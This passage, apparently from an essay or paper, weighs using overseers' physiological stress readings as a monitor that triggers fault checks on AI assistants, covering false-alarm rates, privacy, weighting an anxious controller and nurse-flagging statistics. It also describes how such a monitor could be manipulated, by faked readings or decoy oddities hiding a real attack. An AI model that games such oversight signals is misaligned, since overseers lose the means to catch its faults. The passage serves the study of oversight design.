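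A pass would be more conclusive than a failure. Premise 2 is about what instruments can do in general, so a single monitor that passed would refute it for that kind of task. If a monitor failed, a better one might still succeed.

### Objections

The most obvious objection is that most alarms would be false. In the high-arousal example, about 9.5% of readings are high. If a monitor took a reading every ten minutes, each controller would trigger four or five checks in an eight-hour shift, and about one check in twelve would find a fault. That rate is reasonable if the check is automatic and takes a minute, but not if it takes a technician an hour. Technicians who keep finding nothing may also stop looking carefully. Warning systems that don't use human judgement have the same problem. Gentil and colleagues cite a comparison of five scores, based mainly on vital signs, that would have produced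 over a million false alerts if hospitals had automated them.

People could also manipulate the readings. A controller who wanted the assistant removed could raise her pulse on purpose, and an intruder could create harmless oddities to keep the technicians busy during a real attack. If a reading leads only to a check, a faked alarm does limited damage because the check finds nothing. But these checks still take time, so the organisation would need to limit automatic checks and give overseers a separate way to report an urgent doubt.

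Privacy is a harder problem. An analyst looking for faults needs to know which software was running and when, but not who was stressed. Removing names does little to hide identities in a tower with two controllers, though, and an employer in the European Union would still need the safety exception to use a stress sensor, even if it only wanted to check the machine. CONCERN is less intrusive because it uses records that nurses already keep instead of body sensors. An organisation could similarly start with its logs of checks and overrides, and add sensors only if the sensors found faults that the logs missed.

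Finally, an anxious overseer could have too much influence. Suppose one controller gives a high reading 90% of the time when there is a fault and 30% when there isn't. A high reading from her raises the chance of a fault from 1% to only about 3%, compared with about 8% for her colleagues, so the system should give her readings less weight. Experience can matter too, as reviewers confirmed 68% of the cases flagged by nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% of those flagged by more experienced nurses.

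That discount should apply only to her readings, not to any evidence she can show a colleague.
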